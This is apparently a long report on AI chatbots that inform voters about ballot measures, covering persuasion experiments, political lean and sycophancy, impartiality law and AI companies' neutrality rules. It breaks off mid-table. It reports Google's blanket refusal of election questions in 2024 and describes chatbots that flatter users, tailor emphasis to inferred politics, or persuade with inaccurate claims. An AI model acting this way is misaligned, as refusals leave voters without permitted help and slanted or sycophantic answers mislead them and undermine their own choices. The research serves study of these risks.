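BallotBot made no difference to accuracy on the basic questions. The guide group got 75.7% of the in-depth questions right, and BallotBot raised this by 13.7 points while saving about seven seconds per question. Some of the gain came from faster searching, since about a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in. But a renter looking for one specific answer in a 144-page guide also needs a fast search. In about 11% of exchanges, BallotBot could not find something in the guide and told the user so.

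BallotBot also reduced overconfidence, meaning wrong answers that people felt sure about, by about 13 points on the in-depth questions, or roughly half. Wrong answers of every kind fell by slightly more than half, so people were probably overconfident less often because they made fewer mistakes, rather than because they had learned when to doubt themselves.

The chatbot made people more curious, at least briefly. Participants began by writing down questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. Those with BallotBot later spent 44 seconds looking for the answers, compared with 25 seconds in the guide group, but were no more likely to say they had found them. About 12% of BallotBot users also opened information about another proposition, compared with 7% of the guide group.

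A week later, participants took a similar quiz without the guide or the chatbot, and both groups got about 66% right. A language model also rated the two groups' reasons for their voting intentions as similar in quality. The lack of a difference matters less for someone who fills in a mail ballot with the chatbot open than for someone who votes from memory at a polling place.

After election day, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no detectable effect on turnout. The table shows its effect on "yes" votes, in percentage points. The standard errors were 5.6, 6.8 and 6.3 points, and each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

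| Proposition | "Yes" in the guide group | Change with BallotBot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (minimum wage) | 65.6% | +1.0 | −10.0 to +12.0 |
| 33 (rent control) | 53.3% | +8.6 | −4.7 to +21.9 |
| 36 (criminal penalties) | 52.7% | +9.0 | −3.3 to +21.3 |

Ash and colleagues describe these results as imprecise but generally null. All three intervals include zero, but they also include increases of about 12 points. Proposition 32 failed statewide with 48.7% of the vote, so a shift of less than 1.5 points would have passed it. Different people saw each proposition, so the three estimates can be combined. Their precision-weighted average is +5.6 points, with an interval from −1.3 to +12.6. The experiment therefore leaves open whether BallotBot pushed votes towards "yes" or had no effect.

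A push towards "yes" would fit the research on plain wording, since BallotBot's replies averaged 96 words, far fewer than the guide's entries, but this explanation is speculative. The participants also weren't typical Californians. Fifty-four percent were Democrats and 17% Republicans, and only about 53% of the guide group supported Proposition 36, which won 70% statewide. The comparison also can't detect any slant that BallotBot inherited from the guide, because both groups would have been exposed to it.

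### Other chatbots built for voters

BallotBot was compared with an official guide that many voters never open. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a Stanford-led study with a more realistic comparison. Among 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign, some used an AI voter guide based on information from Ballotpedia, and others used their preferred source of election information.

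People who used the AI guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they were more inclined to vote, felt less hostile towards the other party and chose candidates closer to their policy preferences. Stanford Impact Labs reports the direction of these changes but not their size. The study, *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), also included a national survey in which many adults were open to using AI for voter information but worried about accuracy and bias.

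High ratings for fairness are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of neutrality. A voter who sees only one wording can't know whether another would have given her a different impression. Her trust may even make a slanted answer more effective. In an experiment on political misconceptions with 2,144 people, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that chatbots were less persuasive when people thought the chatbots were biased.

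The Stanford-led team next plans to test the nonprofit VoteMate's assistant, which answers questions about the voter's actual ballot. A separate audit will compare the assistant with leading general-purpose models on accuracy, neutrality and willingness to answer.

CivicChats, a website from researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, is specifically about ballot measures. Its developers explain in *CivicChats* that users can choose between three kinds of conversation:

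- **Q&A** explains what a measure does and the main considerations on each side.
- **Argumentative** gives strong arguments against the user's position.
- **Reflective** asks which values lie behind her reaction and what would change her mind.

The developers require evenhandedness only in the Q&A mode. In the other two modes, the chatbot is supposed to challenge the user, but openly and without leading language. The developers check its behaviour with an evaluation system called CivicEval.

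Users choose the argumentative mode, so it doesn't steer anyone in secret, but it could still affect the two sides unequally. In the surveys by Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz, arguments against a measure moved more people than arguments in favour. If the same holds in conversation, a chatbot that argues equally hard with everyone would change the minds of more "yes" voters than "no" voters.

The team is running an experiment to compare the three modes with sources other than chatbots. It will assess how well people understand a ballot measure, how confident they are and how well they justify their position, and follow up after a month. The team was still looking for participants when UChicago News described the study in *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*

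### Chatbots told to persuade

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with chatbots that took sides instead of staying neutral. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that tried to win them over to Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told it to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

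Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelics. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that support rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics who talked to a chatbot that argued for the measure, and fell considerably among supporters who talked to one that argued against it.

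This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between ballot measures and presidential races. The 15 points come from people who heard the case against their own view, and such people also moved more than average in the presidential experiment. Still, earlier research would predict a larger effect on a ballot measure. Most Americans had settled on an opinion of Trump years before, but few had thought much about psychedelics, and the measure had no candidate whose party could guide them. Similarly, wording affected Californians more on the obscure Proposition 22 than on the heavily contested Proposition 23.

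The Massachusetts conversations also changed opinions on related questions. Among people without a strong view of the measure, those who had talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 8.9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general than those who had talked to the "no" chatbot. The two groups' views on cannabis, which were probably more settled, did not differ significantly.

### Why facts persuade

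In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues removed parts of the chatbots' instructions to test which parts made them persuasive. The table shows how far apart, on a 100-point scale, people who had talked to opposing chatbots ended up in their opinions of the two main candidates.

| Chatbot's instructions | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions | 10.0 | 9.9 |
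| Without facts and evidence | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Without personalisation | – | 8.4 |

Removing facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one.

Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with far more data. According to Vargiu and Nai, nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Extra training for persuasion had a larger effect, making some models up to 50% more effective. A version that combined every technique, including personalisation, moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average and 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

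The most persuasive models put the most information into their answers. A specific claim can give a voter a reason she has never considered, and if she hears ten at once, she probably can't answer or check them all. That would also help explain why chatbots were so persuasive on a ballot measure, which most voters know little about.

The same models also made the most errors. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand of MIT, who worked on both projects: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A likelier explanation is that a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and starts using doubtful ones. Most of the statements Lin and colleagues checked were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though all were instructed to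 be truthful.

These findings show that telling an assistant to "just stick to the facts" isn't enough to make it neutral. The chatbots in the presidential experiment had roughly that instruction, and they moved similar people in opposite directions. Most of their claims were true, so errors can't explain all of the effect, and much of it must have come from which facts each chatbot presented.

### People who only wanted information

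An ordinary assistant has no instruction to support one side, but its answers may still lean politically, and that could influence people who only wanted information. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, at first concluded that this influence occurs, but their newer and stricter experiment does not support that conclusion.

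In the original version of the study, researchers asked 1,500 Americans whether they supported four policy proposals. Before answering some of the questions, chosen at random, people had to spend at least three minutes with a chatbot whose own answers on that subject were unusually liberal or conservative. The chatbot had no instructions to persuade, and two-thirds of the messages people sent were requests for information. People who used the chatbot were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it would have given.

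The 2026 revision of the paper reports a new experiment with 1,523 people. For each of four topics (gun control, immigration, police and taxes), the researchers randomly assigned every participant one of these:

- a liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning model with no instructions beyond staying on topic and behaving naturally
- a liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning model with a mild instruction to argue its side
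- a model told to present both sides
- no conversation

The models without instructions had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 points, and the margin of error allows for an effect of less than two points either way. Instructing the model to argue a side added 10.6 points. Participants couldn't see which instruction the model had received. People who talked to the model that presented both sides gave much the same answers as people who had no conversation.

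It isn't clear why the first result disappeared. The revision used different models and made a different comparison. In the original experiment, people with a chatbot spent a median of 225 seconds on a question, compared with 16 seconds for people without one, so extra time to think might have changed some answers. The revision compares people who talked to liberal-leaning models with people who talked to conservative-leaning ones, so both groups had time to think.

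Aldahoul and colleagues also showed that an answer can lean politically without persuading the reader, so finding a liberal lean in an assistant's answers does not show that the answers change votes. They put 883 real political questions from ChatGPT users to five other models and had three more models judge the responses. The judges rated most responses neutral, but every model produced more liberal responses than conservative ones. The gap ranged from about 7 points for Grok to 23.5 points for a model from the French company Mistral. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

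The new result is reassuring for a renter who asks a neutral question, but it may not apply fully to ballot measures. Most Americans already have opinions about guns and immigration, while a little-known bond measure leaves more room for influence. In an exploratory breakdown, persuasion was strongest on taxes. Participants also answered right after a single conversation, but many people use the same assistant every day.

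### How an assistant adapts to the voter

Neither experiment tested what happens when the assistant knows something about the voter. Suppose two renters ask about the invented county sales tax. Each earns $60,000 and spends $20,000 a year on taxable goods. One mentions that she teaches yoga, and the other that she teaches firearms safety. Their answers could diverge as follows:

1. The assistant reads the details in each question. It may also have access to details from earlier conversations.
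2. It uses income, rent and spending to work out that the tax would cost each renter $100 a year, and to check whether she might qualify for rent assistance.
3. The model chooses its words on the basis of everything in the conversation, including the job. Its training text contains many associations between jobs and politics, so the job can affect the answer even if the model never states a guess about how she votes.
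4. The emphasis changes. The yoga teacher's answer might open with help for tenants, and the firearms instructor's with a doubled tax rate.
5. Each renter responds to what she has read, and the next answer builds on her response, so a small initial difference can grow.

The figure is $100 in both answers, and every sentence in them may be true. Neither renter would notice anything wrong, because neither sees the other's answer.

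An assistant can't avoid the problem by ignoring personal details, since a correct figure depends on them. It has to separate the details that change what the measure does to the household from those that only hint at the voter's politics. For the sales tax, the division might look like this:

| What the voter mentions | What it should change |
|---|---|
| She earns $60,000 | The estimate of her spending, and perhaps whether she qualifies for rent assistance |
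| She rents her home | Whether rent assistance could apply to her |
| She lives next to the planned shelter | The list of effects, which should now include the shelter |
| She works for a homeless charity | The list of effects, if the county might fund her job |
| She teaches yoga or firearms safety | Nothing |
| She calls the measure a "tax grab" | Nothing in the facts, though the assistant could ask what worries her |

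A voter's job usually doesn't affect what a sales tax means for them, but it does if their employer would receive the money. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed list of forbidden personal details and has to consider what each measure does.

Voters can also ask for an answer that reflects their politics, as the Los Angeles voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer did before Claude advised her on the mayor's race. One can object to an assistant giving such advice at all, but Claude didn't have to guess her politics, and she knew the answer took them into account. The yoga teacher made no such request, and an answer written for a typical yoga teacher would not suit her if she opposes new taxes.

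It may be reasonable for an assistant to adjust its answer somewhat without an explicit request. A voter who says she is worried about homelessness probably wants to read about shelters before tax rates, and an assistant that ignored this would be less useful. It can put the shelters first and still tell her about the tax. It starts to flatter her when it leaves out or plays down the effects she would rather not hear about.

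### When the chatbot agrees with the voter

Sycophancy is the more obvious form of the same problem, because the assistant responds to an opinion the voter has expressed. The CivicChats team writes that mainstream chatbots tend to match users' beliefs, citing research by Sharma and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. Mourad Heddaya, a member of the team, told UChicago News that AI assistants also tend to accept the user's framing of a question.

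Direct evidence from election tools is limited and somewhat mixed. In NPR's test, what a voter revealed about her politics affected the answer. Some users of the German chatbot that Zhu and colleagues built worried that it repeated their opinions back to them. Others praised its counterarguments and said these had made them more open-minded. None of this shows how often an assistant changes its account of a ballot measure to suit the voter.

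In experiments by Lin and colleagues, many participants talked to a chatbot that supported their preferred candidate, which gives some idea of how agreement affects voters. In the United States, these conversations made Trump supporters 2.6 points more likely to say they would vote and Harris supporters 2.4 points more likely. The effect was larger among those who had not been certain to vote. In Canada, there was no significant effect among supporters of either candidate, and in Poland the effect appeared only among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski. The chatbots were instructed to encourage supporters, so an assistant that merely agrees might have a smaller effect.

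In the Polish case, personalisation seems to have helped chatbots encourage people to vote. It made little difference to how well chatbots changed people's preferences, but the effect on turnout among Trzaskowski supporters disappeared without it. This is one result in one group, and removing specific details from the chatbot's arguments had a similar effect. If the result holds elsewhere, political tailoring would be more useful for motivating people who already agree than for converting opponents. Many voters skip the question on a ballot measure, so motivating one side's supporters to answer it could change the result even if nobody changed their mind.

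The kind of test that Aldahoul and colleagues ran could also fail to detect sycophancy. They measured whether people moved towards the model's own side, and participants did not tell the model their position before the conversation. A sycophantic assistant takes each user's side instead of its own, so its effects on supporters and opponents could cancel out in the average, as opposite changes did in the German carbon-price experiments.

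## Impartiality rules for officials and AI companies

Election officials had to explain ballot measures impartially long before AI companies did, and many have a legal duty to do so. The companies' task is harder because their rules have to cover millions of private answers that nobody can read in advance.

### What the law asks of officials

California's Elections Code requires the Attorney General to describe a measure's purpose truthfully and impartially. The title and summary must not argue for either side or be likely to prejudice voters, so a true statement can still break the rule. The Legislative Analyst's analysis must also be impartial and understandable to the average voter. The state displays the drafts for 20 days before printing the voter guide, and any voter can ask a court to change them. But a judge needs clear and convincing proof that the text is false, misleading or otherwise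 against the rules, so courts will usually leave a slightly biased title in place.

The UK's Electoral Commission tests proposed referendum questions on members of the public. In 2015 the government planned to ask whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union, with the answers "yes" and "no". The Commission found that some people thought this wording favoured staying. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and having voters choose between "remain" and "leave", and Parliament agreed. Two years earlier, the Commission had advised the Scottish government to drop "Do you agree" from its question about independence because the phrase encouraged people to say yes. In both cases the old and new questions offered the same choice in different words. A developer could test an assistant's standard phrases on readers in the same way, but would have more wording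 to test than the Commission, which has only one question at a time.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's member states on constitutional law, has a code of good practice on referendums. Under the code, a question must be clear and must not mislead voters or suggest an answer. Authorities should tell voters what the referendum would do and make balanced material available well before the vote. The code isn't binding, and it doesn't specify which effects balanced material has to include.

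Swiss law requires the government to inform voters completely, objectively, transparently and proportionately, but allows it to take a side openly. The official booklet includes recommendations from parliament and the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government. AI companies, by contrast, tend to discourage their assistants from recommending a vote but say less about which facts an answer must contain.

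### The Swiss vote that a court annulled

In February 2016, Switzerland voted on a popular initiative to end the "marriage penalty", the extra federal income tax that many two-earner couples pay because the state taxes their combined income. The government stated in its booklet that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-earner couples. In June 2018, according to Swissvotes, the Federal Council admitted that the count had left out couples with children. The correct figure was about 454,000, almost six times as many.

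The initiative had failed narrowly, by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Withdrawal of initiative valid after annulled popular vote* (2020). It would have won the popular vote if 27,537 people, less than 1% of those who voted yes or no, had switched from "no" to "yes". It had already won the required majority of the cantons.

On April 10, 2019, the court annulled the result, the first annulment of a federal vote. It found that "incomplete and intransparent information" from the government had violated voters' freedom, Swissinfo reports. Based on how serious the error was and how close the vote had been, the judges concluded that the outcome could have been different, without requiring proof that it would have been.

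The court had been less willing to intervene over a corporate tax reform that voters narrowly approved in 2008. The Social Democrats complained that the government had underestimated how much revenue the reform would cost. The Swiss Times article *Federal Court has overturned federal vote for the time being* reports that the court dismissed the complaint to preserve legal certainty, because the reform was already in force. Annulling the marriage vote was less disruptive because the initiative had failed and no new tax law depended on the result.

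Voters never got a second vote on the initiative because its sponsors withdrew it, and in October 2020 the court upheld their right to do so. In January 2026 about 670,000 couples were still paying the marriage penalty, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Voters Want ‘Wedding Penalty’ Tax to End, Poll Shows* (2026). Deloitte's *Switzerland abolishes marriage penalty in historic referendum* reports that voters approved ending it that March.

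The court annulled a national vote because of a figure for how many people were affected, which no couple could have used to work out their own gain. An assistant could calculate a Swiss couple's saving correctly and still omit that figure. The legal remedy would also be harder to apply to an assistant. The Swiss duty applies to public authorities, and the judges could compare one printed booklet with the facts. If an assistant gave a wrong figure in thousands of private chats, a court would first have to find out who had seen it.

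### Colorado's tables and prescribed titles

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 21-1321* (2021) goes beyond a general duty of impartiality by specifying some of the numbers and words that voters must see. It requires a table in the state's voter booklet for any measure that changes income tax or state sales tax revenue. The table divides taxpayers into 12 income groups and gives the number of people in each, the group's total tax change and the average change per person. Previously, the booklet needed only an estimate for "the average taxpayer", and only if staff could produce one.

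The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 22-222*, which voters approved in November 2022 as Proposition GG, added a shorter table to the ballot itself for any citizens' initiative that would change the income tax rate. For each of eight income groups, the table lists the average tax now, the average tax if the measure passes and the difference.

The law defines that difference as the tax owed if the measure passes compared with the tax owed if it fails, the same baseline used to calculate a personal impact. However, the first column of the ballot table shows the "current" tax. If current law is about to change, as it was before Proposition 121, subtracting one column from the other could give a different figure from the one the law requires. The table also omits the number of people in each group, so a few multimillionaires get as much space as a large part of the state, and it has no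 column for public services.

The 2021 law also prescribes parts of the ballot title for initiatives whose main purpose is to change tax revenue. The first part of the title for a tax increase comes from the state constitution, which has required it since 1992.

| Type of measure | The title starts with | It must also mention |
|---|---|---|
| State tax cut | The cut, as a percentage | The dollar loss in revenue and the three largest areas of state spending |
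| Local property tax cut | Funding for counties, schools and other districts | The dollar loss in revenue |
| Tax increase | The increase, in dollars | The aim of increasing or improving public services |

The argument for these titles is that voters should see both taxes and the spending they fund. A voter who sees only "cut the income tax" could easily overlook what the tax pays for. Colorado's constitution already made sponsors of a tax increase put the amount first, but sponsors of a tax cut did not have to mention the lost revenue. The bill's short title is the "Ballot Measure Fiscal Transparency Act".

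The opposing case appears in Mercer and Meschke's *Motion for Rehearing* (2022), which two lawyers filed for the sponsors of Initiative 145. The initiative would have limited how fast a property's taxable value could rise, generally to inflation or 3% a year, whichever was lower. The state's Title Board gave it a title announcing a "reduction of $1.2 billion in property tax revenue". Mercer and Meschke argued that this would bias voters against the measure, for several reasons:

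- No district would collect less than it had the year before. Revenue would only grow more slowly.
- The measure didn't require a $1.2 billion reduction, which was a preliminary estimate, and the title did not say which year it referred to.
- Up to a quarter of districts could raise their tax rates automatically to make up the difference.
- The main purpose was to make property values predictable for tax purposes, so the 2021 law should not apply at all.

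They also quoted Governor Jared Polis, who wrote when he signed the law that it did not cover measures that only slow revenue growth. Some of the law's sponsors had since commented publicly on its scope, but the lawyers argued that statements made after a law passes are not evidence of what it was meant to do.

The first objection is about which baseline to use. Revenue would not fall from the previous year, but it would be an estimated $1.2 billion lower than if the measure failed. The second comparison is the right one for deciding how to vote, but a voter who reads only "reduction" may think that schools will have to cut their current budgets. Adding "compared with what districts would otherwise collect" and naming the year would meet the objection without hiding the cost. The argument about purpose is less convincing, because homeowners would want a limit on taxable value mainly to pay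 less tax.

The prescribed wording for state tax cuts has a different weakness, which is factual as well as a matter of framing. It presents a possible effect as certain by stating that the cut "will reduce funding" for state spending. In a surplus year, a tax cut can reduce refunds without affecting services, as with Proposition 121. Even without a surplus, the legislature might spare the three areas that the title has to name and cut something else.

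The title also gives the benefit and the cost in different units. For a cut like Proposition 121, the law would require the title to describe the benefit as a reduction of about 3.3% and the cost as a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars. The renter can't tell from either number that she would save $90, and the cost looks far larger than the benefit. The table that the later law requires partly corrects this by giving the benefit in dollars per taxpayer.

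In the original version of the bill, printed with Mercer and Meschke's motion, the title for a state tax cut began with the services that would lose money. A Senate amendment put the tax cut first and the lost funding second, but kept the lost funding first for local property tax cuts. The law's text gives no reason for treating the two kinds of tax cut differently.

The prescribed wording can also work against higher taxes, because the title of a tax increase must still begin with its cost, a phrase likely to put voters off, before it mentions better services. Only an experiment could show whether the two halves of the title cancel out. In 2024 a federal appeals court declined to block the 2021 wording, reasoning that a ballot title is the government's own speech. That reasoning addresses who may choose the words, not whether they are fair. An assistant that repeats a Colorado title should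 therefore tell the voter that the law dictates part of it, and check whether the stated loss of funding applies in the year she cares about.

### What AI companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on October 29, 2026, with the announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

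OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. ChatGPT users cannot override the hard rules, but they can override a style guideline just by implying it, so a request to talk like a pirate also permits swearing. Objectivity falls between the two. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes it as a default that only an explicit instruction can change. A renter can ask for the best argument for "yes" and get it, but the model should not start arguing for "yes" because she sounds progressive. An earlier version of the Model Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, describes objectivity as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance".

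OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds that personalisation in the company's own products must never override anything ranked above a style guideline, including objectivity. It also rules out using the models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found these commitments unchanged. OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT through its own hidden instructions. This promise doesn't cover other companies' apps that run on its models, so voters who use them have less protection.

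The October update gives more guidance on memory and context. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling the model to use information about a person without overgeneralising, and to work it in silently or naturally where possible. This is convenient for a recipe request, but it makes tailoring harder to notice in an answer about a ballot measure, because the renter can't tell whether the answer drew on her income, her job or last week's complaint about taxes. Listing the personal details used in an answer would let her spot one that should not have affected it.

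The update is also relevant when a voter asks how to vote. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out consequences a person has overlooked and help her reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what she will decide as her decision. It could ask the renter whether the $100 tax matters more to her than rent assistance, but it should not infer from her earlier chats that she is a "no" voter and advise her accordingly.

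Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, and the company published a long new version in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral rather than loaded words and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the best case for most positions on request. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should be direct, so it should say plainly that a measure raises taxes even if the measure's supporters would prefer it not to. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust some of these defaults.

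In the constitution's passage on manipulation, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning, and to treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is a useful check on wording. An assistant could comfortably tell the renter that it gave the yearly cost because she pays tax by the year, but not that it chose "two dollars a week" because the measure sounds better that way. The check works only on choices the assistant can recognise, though, and it may not recognise a habit it picked up in training.

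Google was more restrictive during the 2024 elections, blocking many election questions in its Gemini chatbot and directing people to Google Search instead. But Google's AI search did answer election questions in early 2026, when States United collected its responses.

Here is how each approach would apply to the renter's questions:

| | "What does this measure do to me?" | "So how should I vote?" |
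|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer objectively, without adjusting for her apparent politics | Help her weigh the effects, and argue for one side only if she explicitly asks |
| Anthropic | Give clear facts in neutral words, with both sides of whatever is in dispute | Offer no opinion by default, but make the case for either side on request |
| Google's 2024 limits | Refuse if the system recognises an election question | Refuse and suggest a search |

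A refusal leaves the renter's mistakes uncorrected, and voters can easily get around it by accident. Someone who asks, "What would another half-cent of sales tax cost me?" is asking the same question without mentioning an election, so a filter might let it through.

The other two approaches are not entirely clear about the second question. Someone who asks "How should I vote?" has asked for a recommendation but has not clearly told the assistant to stop being objective. A rule that depends on an explicit instruction needs to distinguish a voter who wants a partisan answer from one who has merely kept asking, as the invented voters did in NPR's test.

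All these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind a new version and because a model may behave differently in situations that training did not cover. Publishing the rules still lets outsiders tell whether a slanted answer breaks them.

Companies can also change their rules during an election, which officials usually can't do once they have printed the ballots. OpenAI's October update came five days before the midterms, after many people had voted by mail. On the same day, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the company made ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. Less flattery is probably good for neutrality, but two neighbours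 who asked about the same measure that weekend could have received answers from models that respond differently.

### Laws on political AI

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating these answers directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The election category excludes tools whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. A separate exemption covers systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, unless they profile individuals.

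The test is what the provider intends the system to do. A campaign's chatbot that tries to win over voters would therefore fit the category, while a general assistant that explains a referendum probably would not. An assistant could push thousands of voters towards "no" by always leaving out uncertain benefits and still fall outside the category if its provider only meant to inform people. VAAs are a harder case because their makers intend them to inform voters but also expect the advice to affect some votes.

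The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

A July 2025 executive order directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 for putting both principles into contracts.

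The order covers what the government buys, so it gives the renter no rights when she uses a chatbot at home, but it could affect her indirectly if a company sells the same model to agencies and to the public. Like the EU's category, the order depends on intent, but a developer may not know that its model describes costs more precisely than benefits.

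## Defining neutrality for a personal-impact answer

The European and American rules on political AI depend on what a developer intends. Philosophers have long argued about whether intention is the right test of neutrality, but for states whose citizens disagree about religion and the good life. *Neutrality and Utility* (Arneson, 1990) starts from the ideal of tolerance, under which a state does not try to favour one sect over another. Liberals such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin extended that ideal to every disputed view of how to live. Arneson later became one of their critics, in essays such as *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy*. An assistant has none of a state's powers, but it also serves people who want opposite things, so the philosophers' distinctions are useful.

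### Aim, treatment and effect

Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates the intention behind a policy, the policy itself and its effects. For an answer about a ballot measure, this gives three possible meanings of neutrality:

- Neutral aim: the developer does not intend to favour a side.
- Neutral treatment: the assistant applies the same rules to both sides.
- Neutral effect: the answer does not change the vote.

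A neutral aim is too weak a standard for neutrality. Patten imagines a government that makes the majority religion official to strengthen the state's authority, without judging whether the religion is true. The aim is neutral, but people of other faiths would still call the policy biased. Similarly, a developer might train an assistant to report only effects it can compute, purely for the sake of accuracy. The assistant's answers would lean against the invented county sales tax and in favour of Colorado's Amendment 87, even though the developer had no political aim.

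Neutral effect has the opposite problem, because almost nothing achieves it. Patten points out that even basic freedoms make some ways of life harder to sustain. In the French carbon tax survey, most households would have gained from the plan, but few people expected to. An answer that corrected this mistake could raise support for the tax, so a rule of neutral effect would forbid it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call an AI that never persuades anyone "pathological", because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes a related point about using a person's initial beliefs as the baseline for harm: people change without manipulation, and many changes are good for them.

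Patten's definition of neutral effect would let a government offset one effect with another, but applying it to an assistant would be absurd. If a renter learned that the sales tax would cost her less than she had feared and began to support it, the assistant would have to add something to put her off again.

Neutral treatment, the meaning Patten defends, is more workable. A philanthropist treats two worthy projects neutrally by giving them equal amounts of money, rather than whatever amounts would make them equally successful. A town that opens a field to every sport on the same terms treats softball and cricket players alike, even if too few people want to play cricket to make up a game. An assistant can likewise treat two campaigns alike and still help one of them if the facts favour it.

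It is hard to tell whether an answer treats both sides of a ballot measure equally. Equal word counts don't show this, since a measure may have one large drawback and five trivial benefits. But an assistant can apply the same standards to both sides, such as how important an effect must be to get a mention and how much evidence a claim needs.

### Whether neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI can be fully neutral because a moderate view is still a political position, silence favours whichever side is already stronger, and neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. They add that nobody can fully verify an answer's consequences or the developer's intentions. Training data can also be slanted, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased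 answer.

Some of these arguments are weaker when applied to a personal-impact answer. A $90 tax saving is a fact about a household, not a moderate political position. Patten also answers the point about values by arguing that one can be neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. For example, the United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. An assistant's reason for neutrality is that voters should have a fair chance to make up their own minds.

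The philosopher Joseph Raz made a more difficult argument, which *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) defends. Raz defined neutrality as helping or hindering both sides equally. He argued that whether someone has done so depends on the baseline, and that there is no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. His example is Uruguay, which had no ties to either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. If Uruguay could have supplied a product that only one of them lacked, it is unclear whether withholding it would have been neutral or would have hindered that country.

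Iwasa also argues, using arithmetic, that a state can't always be equally far from what each citizen wants. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, the state can be equally far from both by providing 1. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would make the distances nearly equal in proportion (994, 999 and 1,004), but nobody wants 1,000. An assistant that refuses every question about an election treats voters equally in a similar way, by giving none of them the answer they asked for.

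A ballot measure removes part of Raz's difficulty, because the baseline for the household's figure is what happens if the measure fails. But an answer can also help or hinder the campaigns, and that effect has several possible baselines. One could compare the voter's opinion after the answer with what she thought before, what she would have thought after reading the official guide, or what she would think if she knew everything relevant.

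Fisher and colleagues also cite Raz, but to support nearly the opposite conclusion from Iwasa's. Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, while Fisher and colleagues quote his remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these eight ways to the renter's question about the county sales tax.

| Approximation | What the renter would get | Main drawback |
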